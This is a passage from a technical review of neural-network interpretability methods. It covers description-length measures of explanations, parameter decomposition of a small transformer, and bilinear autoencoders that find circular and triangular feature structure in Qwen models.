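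$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term on the right measures the complexity of the explanation. The second measures its faithfulness, as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation to match the network. Because the network's parameters are known exactly, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than trading the two terms off against each other. The limit applies to each component separately, so predicting the final output isn't enough.

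The worked example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each component or connection counts as 16.

| Version of the classifier | Components and connections | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Colour partly depends on the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
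| Colour has its own pathway | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest version is also the one a person would probably find clearest. But the order of the results depends on the constants, although Gauderis and colleagues say the exact constants matter less than the order. If each component or connection took 75 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would be the shortest version.

These totals also leave out the effort of relating each component to ideas people already have, which varies from person to person and is much harder to measure. A decomposition can save bits by using parts that are harder to understand, but it improves the explanation only if the saving is larger than the added difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this condition always holds if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires knowing which models are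 easier to interpret, which the measure was supposed to establish. In practice, they suggest favouring properties such as sparsity and hierarchy, in the hope that most of what a capable network does is understandable to humans.

The framework shows what a Backpack and an attention-only transformer each leave unexplained. At 8 bits per parameter, the transformer that computes a Backpack's weights takes about 992 million bits to describe, and the Backpack's decomposition doesn't shorten that description. In an attention-only transformer, each path is simple, but a deep model has trillions of them, so nearly all the complexity is in the connections.

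### Taking apart the weights of an ordinary model

Post-hoc methods look for readable parts in an ordinary trained model. An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder uses a few active features from a large dictionary to imitate the computation between two points, usually the input and output of an MLP layer. Gauderis and colleagues note that a transcoder trained to match one layer can't capture structure that spans several. Features that write to many layers can capture it, but they may no longer correspond to a particular part of the original model.

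Both methods replace something in the model with an approximation, which can greatly reduce the model's performance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the activations of a single layer, the model performed only as well as if it had been trained with 10 percent of the compute.

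Bushnaq and colleagues instead decompose the parameters themselves. They worked on an ordinary transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, including softmax attention and MLP layers with an elementwise nonlinearity. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where each term in the sum is called a subcomponent. It measures how far its input extends along $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. The approximation comes later, in the claim that only a few subcomponents matter for any given token.

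A second network estimates the importance of every subcomponent at every position, from 0 to 1. Training then removes unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, and adjusts the decomposition so that the model's output stays the same. It tries random combinations of removals as well as combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be too weak a test, because two of them might cancel, so that removing both changes nothing but removing one changes the prediction. A decomposition could even pass the weak test with a separate, made-up component for each training text, which would explain nothing about how the model works.

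The 24 decomposed matrices had room for 38,912 subcomponents. The decomposition used about 10,000 of them, and on average 205 mattered at any one position.

| What remains of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

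A loss of 2.94 means a perplexity about 26 percent higher than the original model's, a level the original reached after 12 percent of its training compute. Deliberate attacks do far more damage. A 20-step search for the worst combination of subcomponents to remove, among those the method labels unimportant, produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 320-step search produced 40.2. These subcomponents can therefore determine the output together. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an attack can exploit random interference that hardly ever matters, but they believe that much more robustness is possible.

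The method has one clear advantage over transcoders, which tend to split general features into narrower ones as their dictionaries grow. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Their method also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but not when they trained the methods for the same objective.

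Parameter decomposition can also explain some attention patterns, which the Backpack and the sum of paths leave unexplained. In the second of the four layers, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism in each.

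Explaining a whole prediction is harder. Given the text *< u , v*, the model predicts a closing *>* with a probability of 55 percent. The researchers found 14 subcomponents that reproduced this prediction, but the set failed completely when an attack could switch other subcomponents partly back on. The model is less confident when it predicts *>* right after *u*, and for that prediction they selected a set of 162 subcomponents to withstand such attacks. The resulting diagram shows how strongly each subcomponent influenced the others but not what function connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

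Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the direction in which one subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, *:o*. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the edit. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons, and they call the experiment very preliminary. Because another layer follows the edited one, they can't calculate the edit's effect on the logits in advance, whereas they could for a change to a sense vector.

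### Quadratic features in ordinary models

The algebra of bilinear layers can also help with models that have none. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary transformer with about 600 million parameters. An SAE feature measures how far an activation vector $x$ extends in one direction. A feature of a bilinear autoencoder is quadratic:

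$$z = x^\top Q\,x$$

The autoencoder reconstructs the products of pairs of coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. The eigenvectors of each feature's interaction matrix show which directions the feature depends on. Adding two features gives another quadratic feature, whose interaction matrix is the sum of their matrices.

Quadratic features can describe shapes that a single direction can't. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, while an SAE would need several features to cover the circle piece by piece. Dooms and Gauderis found that the first digits of years form an off-centre circle in the model's activations, and that different uses of *new* form a triangle. They inspected about 50 candidates and saw nonlinear structure in roughly half. A drawback is that these features, like a bilinear layer without biases, have the same value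 for a direction and its opposite.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies a newer version to the 800-million-parameter Qwen 3.5. Features that combined several directions reconstructed the activations better than features limited to one. The paper also compares autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse features. Those with similar settings agreed by more than 90 percent in overall structure but by only 15 to 50 percent in individual features. As with the two versions of *nurse*, nearly the same whole was divided into different parts. The paper concludes that whether a decomposition is true may matter less than whether people can interpret it.

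The eigenvectors describe the autoencoder exactly, but the autoencoder is only a learned approximation of the model's activations. Both papers leave it to future work to change these features and observe the effect. Until someone does, a circle of years shows that the information is present but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

### Exact in a small model or approximate in a large one

The best argument for exact methods is that their results hold for inputs that nobody has tested. Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could prove limits on what a bilinear layer can output. If an explanation keeps only some of an interaction matrix's eigenvectors, and $\mu$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue among the rest, then

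$$|\text{error}| \le \mu\,\|x\|^2$$

for every possible input $x$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and a squared length of 512, the part left out could change the output by at most 51.2. This limit may be too loose to be useful, but it is a proof. Exact comparisons of whole networks, such as tensor similarity, also need no test data. An average error measured on ordinary text offers no such protection, as the attacks on the 67-million-parameter model show.

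The best argument for approximate methods is that people can apply them to models already in use. A guarantee about a Backpack does not apply to GPT-4, and rebuilding a leading model as a Backpack may be impossible or could make it much less capable. An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it identifies one dangerous mechanism and researchers confirm it by intervening on the model. So far, though, the method with the strictest test of its explanations has worked only on a language model smaller than the original Backpack, and the methods used on much larger models are less strict.

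The two approaches can also be combined. The transformer that computes a Backpack's weights is less than twice the size of the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and applying their method to it could approximately explain the weights. The Backpack already gives an exact account of the sense vectors that those weights multiply.
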